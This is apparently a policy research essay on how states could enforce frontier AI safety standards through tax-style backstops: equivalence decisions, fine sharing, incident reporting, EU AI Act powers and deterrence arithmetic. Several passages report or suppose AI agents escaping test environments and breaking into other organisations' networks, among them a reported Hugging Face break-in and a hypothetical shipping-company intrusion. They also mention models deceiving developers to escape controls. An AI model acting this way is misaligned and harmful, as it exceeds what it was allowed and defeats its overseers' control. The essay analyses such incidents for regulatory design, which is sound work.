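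Supporters of Pillar Two argued that it would enforce itself. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, said in 2022 that once enough countries had joined, a country that stayed out would forgo tax revenue that others could collect. If AI standards worked the same way, A, B and C could start alone and expect the home state to follow.

Cui argues that the reasoning fails for the home states of large companies. He measures a country's interest by its national income. If Germany taxes a German company's foreign profits, the money stays in Germany, but if Singapore taxes them first, the money leaves. By adopting the income inclusion rule, Germany gives low-tax countries a reason to raise taxes on German companies, because the companies would have to pay 15% anyway.

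He takes his figures from the economists Clemens Fuest and Florian Neumeier. If Germany adopted the rule and no other country reacted, it could collect €5.1–6.7 billion a year on profits that other countries now tax lightly. If those countries all introduced domestic top-up taxes, they would collect that money instead. Germany would then gain only €1.7–1.9 billion, which would come from its companies moving less profit abroad. Cui concludes that a government concerned with national income should not adopt the rule, and that the UTPR does not change this, since the low-tax countries would still collect first.

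He also doubts that the UTPR puts much pressure on low-tax countries to abolish their tax breaks. Suppose a company will invest $100 only if it earns at least $10. A low-tax country offers a project that earns $9 and adds a $1 tax break. Another country, where the company has a project earning $12, applies the UTPR and takes back the $1. The tax break is then worthless, so the company does not invest in the low-tax country. But it would not invest there without the tax break either, so the country gains nothing by abolishing it. If the project in the UTPR country earned only $10, the company could leave that country and keep the tax break.

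The UTPR can put pressure on a home state over what its companies do at home, which is the important case for AI, even though Cui thinks it is weak elsewhere. When a home state gives its own company a tax break, the money stays in the country, but if a foreign state takes the same amount under the UTPR, the money leaves. The home state then does better by withdrawing the tax break and collecting the tax itself.

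One reply to Cui is that a floor under tax rates lets high-tax countries raise their own rates, which may be worth more than the money they lose. Cui answers that nobody has shown the gain to be that large, and that 15% is still well below the rate in many home states. Others point to the number of adopters. Goldstein (2026), in *Despite US exemptions, the show goes on*, counts more than 65 countries that have begun to implement the tax. This is decent evidence against a quick collapse but weaker evidence about self-interest, since an EU directive required all 27 member states to legislate, and several other countries adopted only the domestic tax, which brings them revenue.

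Cui also acknowledged that home states might retaliate. Republicans in the US House of Representatives had introduced a bill to do so in May 2023.

### How the United States won an exemption

The Biden administration helped to broker the 2021 agreement, but Congress never adopted the tax. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order declaring that the agreement had no force in the United States without an act of Congress, and signalling retaliation against countries that applied it to American companies. In May the House of Representatives included Section 899 in a large tax bill. The section would have imposed extra US taxes on people and companies from countries with "unfair foreign taxes", a category that included the UTPR.

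On 28 June the G7 announced a deal. According to Vella (2025), in *The Global Minimum Tax and The Future of International Taxation*, the other members agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the income inclusion rule and the UTPR, on their domestic and foreign profits, and the United States agreed to drop the retaliatory tax. Three days later the Senate passed its bill without Section 899, which had secured the exemption in about five weeks without ever being enacted.

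John Vella, who teaches tax law at Oxford, is reluctant to call this a simple capitulation. Section 899 would also have hurt the United States by making it less attractive to foreign investors. But the other governments had to weigh the damage to their own companies against a rule whose legality was in doubt. Vella also says the United States broke its 2021 promise to accept other countries' use of the tax. One administration's consent did not bind the next, so an adopting state should not rely on a similar political promise about AI.

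The Inclusive Framework turned the deal into rules on 5 January 2026. Under this "side-by-side" package, a company can choose the exemption if its home state has a qualifying tax system. The OECD text sets these conditions:

- The home state's corporate tax rate is at least 20%, after adjustment for general deductions.
- It has a minimum tax of at least 15% that covers a substantial part of the profits large groups earn there.
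- It taxes its companies' foreign profits, including profits they have not brought home, and has rules against shifting profits to avoid tax.
- There is no material risk that its large companies, taken together, pay less than 15% at home or abroad.
- It gives companies credit for the domestic top-up taxes they pay in other countries.

Other countries can apply in 2027 or 2028. In January DLA Piper (2026) described the United States as the only country that qualified.

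The domestic top-up taxes remain fully in place. In the example, Z may still collect $100 million from D even if D's home state is the United States. Companies from non-qualifying countries remain subject to all three taxes. The package also requires that a country's domestic tax be no lighter for American groups if other states are to recognise it. This condition addresses a danger Cui had pointed out, that a low-tax country would do best by taxing only the companies that other states would otherwise tax. Low-tax countries now have more reason to attract American companies, so whether the condition holds will be a fair test of his theory.

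### A concession or an equivalence decision

Governments presented the exemption as an equivalence decision. According to RegFollower, the Dutch finance ministry told parliament that the package sets criteria for recognising certain national tax systems, specifically the American one, as equivalent to Pillar Two. The law firm Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) gives the same reason, that existing US law taxes profits robustly enough.

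This argument has some merit. Trump's first administration introduced an American minimum tax on foreign profits, which is now 14%. But it applies to a company's worldwide average rate, while Pillar Two applies to its rate in each country. Suppose an American company earns $1 billion in a country that charges no tax and $1 billion in one that charges 28%. Its average rate is 14%, so it meets the American minimum. Under Pillar Two, it would owe another $150 million on the untaxed profit. Jeff Goldstein, a former Biden official, concedes that this difference matters more than the gap between the American rate of 14% and Pillar Two's 15%.

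The order of events also counts against the official account. The G7 granted the exemption in June 2025 and the tests followed six months later, so the tests did not decide who was exempt.

The outcome was probably an equivalence decision that the adopting states negotiated under threat. It was a failure for the UTPR, which no longer applies to companies from the country it was most needed for. The minimum tax as a whole did better. Daniele Majorana even argues that the American challenge strengthened it by shifting enforcement to the countries where companies earn their profits. But he worries that India and China may now design their own minimum taxes and demand the same treatment.

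When the other G7 governments gave way, they could point to an existing American minimum tax. A would have less to point to if the United States threatened tariffs over an AI backstop now. It could recognise only a voluntary framework and a few state laws as equivalent, so it would have to either resist the threat or grant an exemption and get little in return.

The outcome of the tax dispute suggests a way to limit that risk. Countries kept their taxes on profits earned within their own borders and gave up claims to profits earned elsewhere. A could likewise keep a firm rule that any frontier model on sale in A has passed an adequate test, but be flexible about who runs the test. It could use its claims over D's internal models for bargaining.

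### Deciding whether a home state's AI rules are equivalent

The adopting states should decide on equivalence together. If each decided alone, D's home state could pressure C, the smallest market, and then cite C's approval against the other two. Under the tax package, the Inclusive Framework decides, and the country under review is a member of it. For AI it would be better to let the home state argue its case and answer questions but not vote. A, B and C could decide by majority, so a threat against one of them would not be enough to win approval.

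They should also look at what happens in practice. The OECD rules do this in part. A country with a 20% tax rate that lets companies deduct a quarter of their income counts as having a 15% rate, and therefore fails. An AI regulator could apply the same logic to a testing law that exempts most models. It could also check how many models the home state's officials tested last year, whether they ever delayed a release, and how many qualified testers they employ. The most useful evidence would come from retesting a few models that the home state had passed. If A's experts found dangerous capabilities that the first testers had missed, A should give the text of the law little weight.

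The tax rules also help with the problem of Californian law. A country may count state or provincial taxes towards the 20% only if the combined rate reaches 20% even in the state or province with the lowest tax. By that standard, California's AI law would not make the United States equivalent, since most American states have no such law. This seems right for a decision about a whole country, but harsh on a developer that California does regulate. A could instead recognise developers individually, and treat D as covered for as long as Californian law bound it and Californian officials enforced that law. This would mean more work for A and a dispute with the US federal government over why A deals with a state government.

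Recognition can also be partial. The tax package has a second, smaller exemption for countries that tax domestic profits adequately but not foreign ones. Similarly, an adopting state could accept the home state's tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, for example, but still require its own tests of whether it helps with biological weapons.

The tax package is weakest on how long recognition lasts. A qualifying country must report a major change in its law within three months, and the Inclusive Framework will then "consider the best path forward". The framework will review the whole system by 2029, but recognition doesn't lapse automatically. Three years is a long time in AI, and three months is long enough for a developer to release a model that the old rules would have stopped. A decision to recognise a home state's AI rules should expire after a year or two unless the adopting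 states renew it, and the home state should report a planned change before it takes effect. An adopting state should also be able to suspend recognition immediately after a serious incident that the home state's testing should have prevented.

A needs to write this procedure into its law from the start. Mondaq's *Tax trends and developments for MNEs in 2026* reports that the EU seemed to think Article 32 of its minimum tax directive allowed the American exemption without amending the directive, but questions how robust that approach is. A state without such a clause would have to ask its parliament to change the law while the home state was threatening retaliation.

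### Dividing one fine among several states

Suppose D releases an untested model in A, B and C, the home state does nothing, and the three states agree on a single fine of $1.2 billion for the breach. They could split the fine in proportion to D's revenue in each state, or use the UTPR formula with the same employee and asset figures as before.

| State | Fine by revenue | As a share of D's yearly profit there | Fine by UTPR formula | As a share of D's yearly profit there |
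|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600m | 37.5% | $480m | 30% |
| B | $360m | 37.5% | $300m | 31% |
| C | $240m | 37.5% | $420m | 66% |
| Together | $1,200m | 37.5% | $1,200m | 37.5% |

Revenue is the better basis. It roughly follows how much each state's residents use the model, and in this example it takes the same share of D's profit in every market. The UTPR formula would give C two-thirds of D's annual profit in C because C hosts a data centre, which might persuade D to build the next one elsewhere. Cui makes the related point that a country cannot collect more under the UTPR than the company earns there, because the company would leave. The states should count revenue by where the customers are, since D could otherwise send all its invoices from one office.

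The states also have to agree on what happens if one of them drops out. If C's share passed to the others, A would collect $750 million and B $450 million, so D would gain nothing by pressuring C. Reassigning the share makes sense when C agrees that D broke the rules but cannot collect or is afraid to.

Collecting C's share is harder to defend if C has decided that the home state's tests were good enough, because A and B would then be punishing D on behalf of a state that found no breach. In a similar case, the tax package allows a country that is late in adopting the American exemption to collect only its own share of the UTPR, as if the exempting countries were still collecting theirs. Under that rule, A would receive $600 million and B $360 million, and D would save $240 million. Deciding equivalence jointly would prevent most such disagreements.

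### Where the tax analogy fails

Other states can correct a tax shortfall by collecting the missing money. If Z undertaxes D by $100 million and A, B and C collect that amount, D has paid the minimum. But if D skips a safety test and pays a $1.2 billion fine, the model is still untested. The fine may persuade D to test its next model, but it doesn't protect a hospital from an attack that uses this one.

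An AI backstop therefore has to get the missing test done before the model is released, as well as impose a penalty. Tax officials can calculate a shortfall after the year has ended, but A has to know before the release whether the home state has tested the model. A could require D either to submit the home state's results eight weeks before the release or to book a test with a laboratory that A has approved, and fine D if it did neither. D would then know in advance which rule applied. A late test still has some value if D sells the model through an API, but much less if D has published the weights.

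Judging a country by its average is also more dangerous in AI than in tax. The American exemption depends on how large companies are taxed as a group over time, so one company paying 12% does not disqualify the country if the others pay more. That is reasonable for revenue, but if a home state tests four AI developers thoroughly and lets a fifth release whatever it likes, the fifth may cause a disaster. A should be able to withdraw recognition for one developer without withdrawing it for the whole country.

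AI is easier than tax in one respect, because every country can use the same good safety test, whereas two countries cannot both keep the same dollar of tax. That is why Cui expects home states to resent losing revenue to low-tax countries. D's home state would lose nothing if A, B and C relied on its test results, and they would save the expense of testing. But because a test costs money and benefits everyone, each state is tempted to leave the work to another. A backstop that charges D for the test removes most of that temptation for the adopting states, but it requires A to have testers who can do the work if the home state does not.

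## Requiring reports when the home state does not

State A cannot fine developer D for skipping a test, or judge whether the home state's tests are any good, until it knows what D and the home state have done. Victims will tell officials about some failures, but others are found only when a developer searches its own records. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, and no regulator held the records of those runs.

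A report is also a smaller imposition on the home state than a fine. A fine takes money out of the home state's economy and implies that one of its companies broke the law. A report is only a document, which the home state can collect itself and pass on to A.

The simplest arrangement would be for governments to share what they already know. France, which holds the G7 presidency this year, proposed a group to test advanced models and exchange data on incidents. UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the United States would not join the other six members in a statement and that a White House official called the idea vague and likely to create bureaucracy. France plans to raise the proposal again in December. Until such a group exists, A needs a fallback reporting requirement of the kind tax authorities have used for about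 ten years.

### Country-by-country reporting

In 2015 the OECD published a plan for making large companies disclose where they earn their money. It was Action 13 of the Base Erosion and Profit Shifting (BEPS) project against tax avoidance. Under the plan, a corporate group with annual revenue of at least €750 million reports its revenue, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets in each country where it operates.

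Normally the parent company files one report with its own tax authority within a year of the end of the financial year. That authority sends copies to the other countries, so D's subsidiary in A files nothing. Under the OECD's model law, A may demand a report from the subsidiary only in one of three situations:

1. The home state does not require the parent company to file.
2. The home state has a general treaty with A on sharing tax information, but the two have no working agreement to exchange these particular reports by the deadline.
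3. The home state has such an agreement but has wrongly suspended the exchange, or persistently fails to send the reports. A must notify the subsidiary of this "systemic failure" first.

The second condition protects a home state that A has never asked for a treaty. An AI regulator should not copy it word for word, because so few treaties on sharing AI safety reports exist that the condition would almost never be met.

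D can also avoid filing separately in A, B and C by naming one of its companies as a substitute filer, which the OECD calls a surrogate parent. If D picks its subsidiary in B, A and C must accept that subsidiary's filing as long as B's law requires such reports, B exchanges them with A and C without systemic failure, and D has told the governments concerned.

The sales subsidiary that has to file may not have the figures. Under the EU's version of the rule, it must ask its parent for them. If the parent refuses, the subsidiary must file whatever it has and report the refusal, so the tax authority knows that information is missing and who withheld it.

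The backstop seems to have had some effect on the United States. The US Treasury adopted its own reporting rule in 2016, partly so that American companies would not have to file with many foreign governments. The American rule began several months later than most, so the OECD let American parent companies file voluntarily at home for the missing period and asked other countries to accept those reports. The threat of foreign filing was probably not decisive, because the US had helped design the system and wanted the data too. Still, the US accepted this backstop but later fought the one that let other countries tax American profits.

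The EU has since used a similar trigger for companies that deal in crypto-assets. Under a directive known as DAC8, which has applied since January 2026, a foreign provider with customers in the Union must register in one member state and report those customers' transactions there, even if it has no subsidiary in the Union. The provider is exempt if it already reports to a home state that passes equivalent data to the member states.

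### How FATCA made foreign banks report

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, dealt with a harder case. The US government wanted foreign banks to report on their American customers, and many of those banks had no office in the United States. But nearly all of them, or their clients, held American shares and bonds.

A bank that cooperates identifies its American customers and reports their names, taxpayer numbers, balances and income every year. If it refuses, anyone who pays it American interest or dividends must withhold 30% and send it to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. A bank with $100 million a year of such income would lose $30 million of it, even if it had never helped an American evade tax. Withholding began in July 2014.

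Under the law, a bank that withheld a client's name from American officials would lose 30% of its American income, but a Swiss banker who gave them the name could be committing a crime at home. The US Treasury solved this by offering two kinds of intergovernmental agreement, and more than 100 governments accepted one or the other. Under Model 1, the home state changes its law to require the bank to report to the state's own tax authority, which passes the data to the IRS. The bank then breaks no secrecy rule by reporting. Under Model 2, which Switzerland chose at first, the bank reports directly to the IRS with its government's permission. For customers who do not consent, it sends only totals, and the IRS then asks the government for the details.

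FATCA was much better at getting reports than at raising money. Congress's tax staff had predicted $8.7 billion of extra revenue over ten years. In 2022 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the IRS had spent about $574 million on the law and could document only about $14 million in revenue from its own compliance work. Many reports lacked a valid taxpayer number, so officials could not match them to a tax return. The $14 million leaves out tax from people who declared their accounts because they expected to be caught, so it understates the benefit, but nobody knows by how much. The banks' costs probably ran to billions of dollars, but there is no reliable total.

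The reports did show how much money Americans held abroad. Johannesen, Reck and colleagues used them in *The Offshore World According to FATCA* (2023) to estimate that about 1.5 million American taxpayers had roughly $4 trillion in foreign accounts in 2018, almost half of it in tax havens.

A could apply similar withholding only to money that flows from A to D. Withholding 30 per cent of D's $4 billion in sales there would take $1.2 billion a year, more than twice the cost of meeting the whole standard. D would almost certainly report rather than pay. But D's home state would probably treat the levy as a tariff on its exports, and A does not control anything as hard to avoid as the American capital market. The agreements are more useful to copy, because they let a reluctant home state collect the information itself.

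### Drafting a reporting backstop for AI

An AI backstop would need four kinds of report. The deadlines in the table are taken from existing rules where possible. The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to submit a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, and California asks large developers for a summary of risks from internal use every three months.

| Report | Contents | Deadline |
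|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How D tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds one | Every year, and after a major change |
| Evaluation results | Tests, methods, results and the name of any outside tester | Eight weeks before release |
| Serious incident | What the model did, whom it affected and how D responded | First notice within five days, full report later |
| Internal use | Whether D uses a model more capable than any it sells, for what purpose and under what controls | Every three months |

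The internal-use report has the weakest legal basis, because D may never offer the model in A. But it requires much less of D than a test does, and A could limit it to a page or two. An adopting state has a stronger claim to incident reports when a model reaches computers in its territory, because the harm occurs there.

If D has a local affiliate, the affiliate should file the reports. Otherwise, the authorised representative that D appoints in order to sell there should file them. Neither is likely to know much about what happens in D's laboratories, so A needs a rule like the EU's for tax, which requires the filer to ask head office for the information and disclose any refusal. Reports from cloud providers and deployers are a poor substitute for D's own, but A can use them to check what D reports. A cloud provider knows who rented which computers and when, and a deployer, such as a bank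 that uses D's model, may see the model do something dangerous. A should ask them only for facts they already hold, since neither can judge whether D's tests were sound.

A should accept a home-state filing in place of its own on four conditions:

1. The home state requires the report by law, or D has filed it there voluntarily and faces a penalty for lying.
2. The report covers the same subjects and arrives by the same deadline.
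3. A receives a copy, either from the home state or from D.
4. The home state has not repeatedly failed to collect or pass on reports.

The third condition differs from the tax rules, which require the copy to come from the other government. If the home state refuses to deal with A, D can send the copy itself and need not write a second report. A would also have to let D name one adopting state to receive everything, as the tax system does.

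D will object that its reports contain trade secrets, such as training methods that a competitor would pay for. Companies make the same objection to most regulators, and the usual safeguards work fairly well here. A can limit who reads the report, punish leaks and ask only for what it needs. A can usually find out whether a model can detect flaws in a hospital's software without knowing how D trained the model.

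Security-sensitive findings are riskier to share. A report on how a model broke out of its test environment could help an attacker repeat the breakout, and if three governments hold copies, a spy could steal it from any of them. D should therefore send the adopting states a short notice naming the model, the date, the kind of harm and the countries affected. A few experts with security clearance from the state that receives D's reports could read the technical details on D's computers, without taking a copy.

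The home state may also forbid D to disclose something, such as a flaw that D's model found in the home state's defence networks. An agreement like FATCA's Model 1 would let the home government remove the dangerous details and pass on the rest. Without such an agreement, A should require D to say that a ban exists, identify the report it affects and supply everything else. It would be unfair to fine D for obeying a genuine criminal law, but A need not admit a model to its market while test results are missing. D would then have reason to ask its government to lift the ban, as foreign banks had reason to ask theirs for an agreement with the United States. Some states may respond with a general ban on cooperating, known as a blocking statute.

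If D files nothing, A can fine it or presume that it has broken the standard. A fine suits a late or incomplete report. A presumption works better when test results are missing, because D can easily disprove it. A would presume that D did not test the model and keep the model off the market until D shows otherwise. A presumption would be wrong for incidents, since D may have had none to report. A could instead require D to sign a statement every quarter that it has looked for incidents and either reported them or found none. If D then hides an incident, it has made a false statement, which is usually easier to punish than a failure to report.

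### The AI Act's information powers in use

The EU has been able to demand reports from foreign developers since 2 August 2026. Until then it largely depended on their goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new cybersecurity model in May, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access. Only Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly. A Commission spokesman warned that the EU would ensure access "if needed" once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

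Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model for its documentation and for anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the possible fines. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these developers, sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on the 26th.)

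More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request. Most of the requests were probably about copyright, since Mondaq puts more than 30 companies in that group alone. All of these companies had failed to publish summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. In a second set of requests, on safety, the Commission asked how developers secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, as the German news agency dpa reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

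It is less clear whether the companies had to answer. Dpa called the requests binding, and Mondaq describes fines both for ignoring an Article 91 request and for giving a misleading reply. But Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, as opposed to models, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is misleading. Virkkunen said in November that every company had replied, and no refusal has become public, so nobody has had to settle the question.

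The replies did not give the Commission a full account of the summer's incidents, and on 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Concealment does not fully explain the gaps, since officials had said in July that both companies told the Commission about incidents before making them public, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. Virkkunen attributed the gaps to developers sometimes not knowing what their agents are doing. A reporting duty can fix this only if it also requires developers to check.

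The Commission's new questions cover how many incidents happened, which models caused them, what happened in Europe and what the companies have changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. They also cover reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Nearly all of these questions could have gone to the companies on a standard form within days of the first incident, but the Commission was asking some of them four months after the Hugging Face break-in.

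The companies could also dispute the Commission's right to ask. Some lawyers think that the Act's exemption for testing before release covers these incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That policy is sensible, but the wording of the exemption gives it only modest support. An adopting state's law should state that a duty to report incidents also covers tests.

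#### Checking whether a report is true

In an open letter to EU leaders this autumn, three safety groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. Their complaint is fair, since a written report alone does little to show that its claims are true.

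*Article 92*, in the European Commission's official online text, is meant to fill that gap by letting the AI Office evaluate a model when the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or when the office is investigating risks on a European scale, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It must first consult a board of member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

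Under the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may demand the model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It may also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. If A had the same power, it could prevent D from studying A's tests and training its next model to pass them. To protect trade secrets, experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain security procedures, and the Commission must consider the experts' contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

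If a developer abroad refuses access, the Commission can only fine it or restrict its model in Europe. There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92 yet. It prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and turns to its formal powers when these are not enough, according to its publication *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

A shortage of staff may limit the AI Office more than the law does. In July the office had 145 people, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It had about one compliance official for each company that received a request in August, and those officials have other work. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the safety group SaferAI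 argued that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. FATCA's results support her advice, because the IRS had far more staff and still collected more reports than it could use.

Insiders can provide a check that takes fewer resources. The AI Office has opened an anonymous channel through which a developer's employees and contractors can report breaches and answer follow-up questions (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Companies that build products on another company's model can complain separately. An engineer in D's home state would still risk losing her job and possibly being prosecuted there, so the channel will probably work best for people who have already left or who work in the Union.

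### Filings under American state laws

If D's home state is the United States, no federal law requires D to report, but state laws may. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to what A needs. A large developer must publish a safety framework, and a report whenever it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

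The law's definition of an incident is much narrower than A would want. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report in California. A could accept SB 53 filings for the framework and internal use but would need to require separate incident reports.

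The Californian office also has no clear power to send reports abroad. The law lets it pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. D could instead send A the same document directly. A would have some reason to trust it, because California can penalise a developer for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. However, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company with D's revenue.

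New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It largely follows the Californian text but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. A would get reports sooner under it, though the definition of an incident would not necessarily be wider. Illinois's SB 315 is harder to assess because the four duties that CSIS found in every bill it compared concern safety frameworks and risk assessment, not incident reports. A should therefore read the bill's incident rules separately before accepting reports filed under them.

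All three laws could disappear, since the federal government opposes state regulation of AI. Under a backstop, if Congress preempted SB 53 or a court struck it down, D's Californian filings would no longer meet A's conditions and D would again have to report to A, without A having to make a new decision. This would give developers that dislike foreign reporting a modest reason to defend the state laws.

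### An incident at Developer D

Suppose that on 1 March D is testing a new model in its home state, where no law requires incident reports. The model's agents leave the test environment, enter the network of a shipping company in B and copy its customer records. D's engineers notice on 4 March and shut the agents down. The home state never asks D about the incident.

Because there is no home-state report, the backstop applies, and D has until 9 March to send a first notice. D has named A as the state that receives its reports, so its affiliate there files a one-page notice, which A forwards to B and C. B can then warn the shipping company while the stolen records are still worth protecting. B has a strong claim to the report because the harm happened there. A's and C's claims rest on D's sales of other models, which justify a short notice but would be a weak basis for demanding the new model's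 weights.

D might instead say nothing, and sign a statement at the end of March that it has found no incidents. In April the shipping company discovers the intrusion and tells B. The company's logs lead to computers owned by a cloud provider in C, which identifies D as the customer. B asks D's affiliate for the records. The affiliate hands over the few it has and reports that head office refuses to send the rest. B can now prove that D's agents entered the network, that D missed the deadline and that its statement was false. It cannot yet prove which model was responsible or why D's controls failed. B's law could let it presume that D's safety framework, which also covers the models D sells in B, is inadequate until D produces the records.

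Whether D would stay silent depends largely on its chance of being caught. Suppose a report would cost D $100 million in repairs and delays, and B would order the same repairs if it found out another way. If D thinks the chance of discovery is 20%, its expected cost of staying silent is 20% of that $100 million plus 20% of any penalty for concealment. Reporting is then cheaper only if the penalty exceeds $400 million. If whistleblowers, victims and cloud providers raise the chance of discovery to 50%, a penalty of just over $100 million is enough.

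## Setting a fine and collecting it abroad

A fine for hiding an incident or skipping a safety test deters developer D only if D expects to pay it. D may expect to pay much less than the fine state A announces, because A's officials may never discover the breach, a court may annul the fine, or D may keep its money where A cannot seize it.

### When a fine is large enough

Assume for now that D cares only about money and looks one year ahead. It will comply if

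C ≤ p × q × F

Here C is the yearly cost of complying (not state C), F is the fine, p is the chance that an adopting state discovers the breach and imposes a fine that survives any legal challenge, and q is the share of the fine it collects. The right-hand side is the amount D would pay on average if it broke the rules.

Complying costs D $0.5 billion a year. Suppose the three adopting states set a joint fine of 3% of D's worldwide turnover, which is $1.2 billion, and p and q are both 0.5. The expected fine is 0.5 × 0.5 × $1.2 billion, or $0.3 billion, so D saves $0.2 billion a year by ignoring the standard.

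The smallest fine that would lead D to comply is the cost of complying divided by p × q. Here that is $2 billion, or 5% of turnover. The states could instead keep the fine at 3% and make D post a bond before it sells anything. They would then collect the whole fine whenever they imposed one, so q would be 1.

| Design | Fine | p | q | Expected fine | D's cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
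| 3% fine | $1.2bn | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.30bn | Break the rules |
| 5% fine | $2.0bn | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.50bn | Comply, but only just |
| 3% fine with a bond | $1.2bn | 0.5 | 1 | $0.60bn | Comply |
| 3% fine with better detection | $1.2bn | 0.85 | 0.5 | $0.51bn | Comply, but only just |

A bigger fine is the easiest of these changes to write into law, but it does little if the states cannot collect it. With q at 0.1, the fine would have to reach $5 billion even if the states caught every breach.

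The result also depends on which costs D counts. If testing delayed D's releases and the delay cost another $0.5 billion a year in lost sales, complying would cost $1 billion and even the bond would not be enough. But a fine can also lose D customers, since a bank or hospital may not want to buy from a developer that a regulator has just punished. Nobody has good figures for p either, because nobody can count the breaches that regulators never found.

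### When the developer would rather leave

D can also stop selling in the adopting states. It will do so if even the cheaper of its other two options costs more than the market is worth:

min(C, p × q × F) > π

where π is D's yearly profit in that market before the cost of complying. D earns $3.2 billion a year in the three states together, so it has no reason to leave. A much larger fine would not drive it out either, because D could always avoid the fine by spending $0.5 billion on compliance.

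But no fine can make D spend more on compliance than the market is worth to it. If state C were the only adopting state, that limit would be $0.64 billion. If C then tightened the standard until compliance cost D $0.7 billion, D would leave the market if the expected fine were large and keep selling untested models if it were small.

D's profit in the adopting states also affects whether it pays a fine. Suppose D has no assets that the adopting states can seize, and they bar it from their markets until it pays. If all three act together, D earns $2.7 billion a year in those markets after compliance costs, so it would recover a $1.2 billion fine in less than six months. If C were the only adopting state and imposed the same fine, D would earn only $0.14 billion a year there after compliance costs. Recovering the fine would take more than eight years, so D would leave without paying. A small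 state therefore gains little from basing its fines on worldwide turnover unless larger states join it.

### The AI Act's cap

Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any developer with turnover above €500 million. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, reads the cap as based on the turnover of the whole corporate group, so a developer would not be able to reduce its maximum fine by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

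The Commission may fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules on models, withholding information or giving misleading information, ignoring a corrective measure, or refusing access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission must also show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. In March 2026 a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million privacy fine on Amazon because the national regulator had not assessed negligence, even though the court agreed that Amazon had broken the law, as PPC Land reported in *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

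*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. As of late November, no fine has become public. Large EU investigations usually take years, so it is too early to conclude much from this.

The 3% is also a ceiling. The Commission must keep each fine proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach, so the $0.3 billion in D's example is close to the most D would expect to pay at those odds. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* explains that the same Act allows fines of up to 7% of turnover for AI practices it bans outright. At 7%, D's maximum fine would be $2.8 billion and its expected fine $0.7 billion, which is more than the cost of complying. European lawmakers have therefore already accepted a rate that would deter D, but they did not apply it to the makers of the most capable models.

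### Turnover-based, daily and per-violation fines

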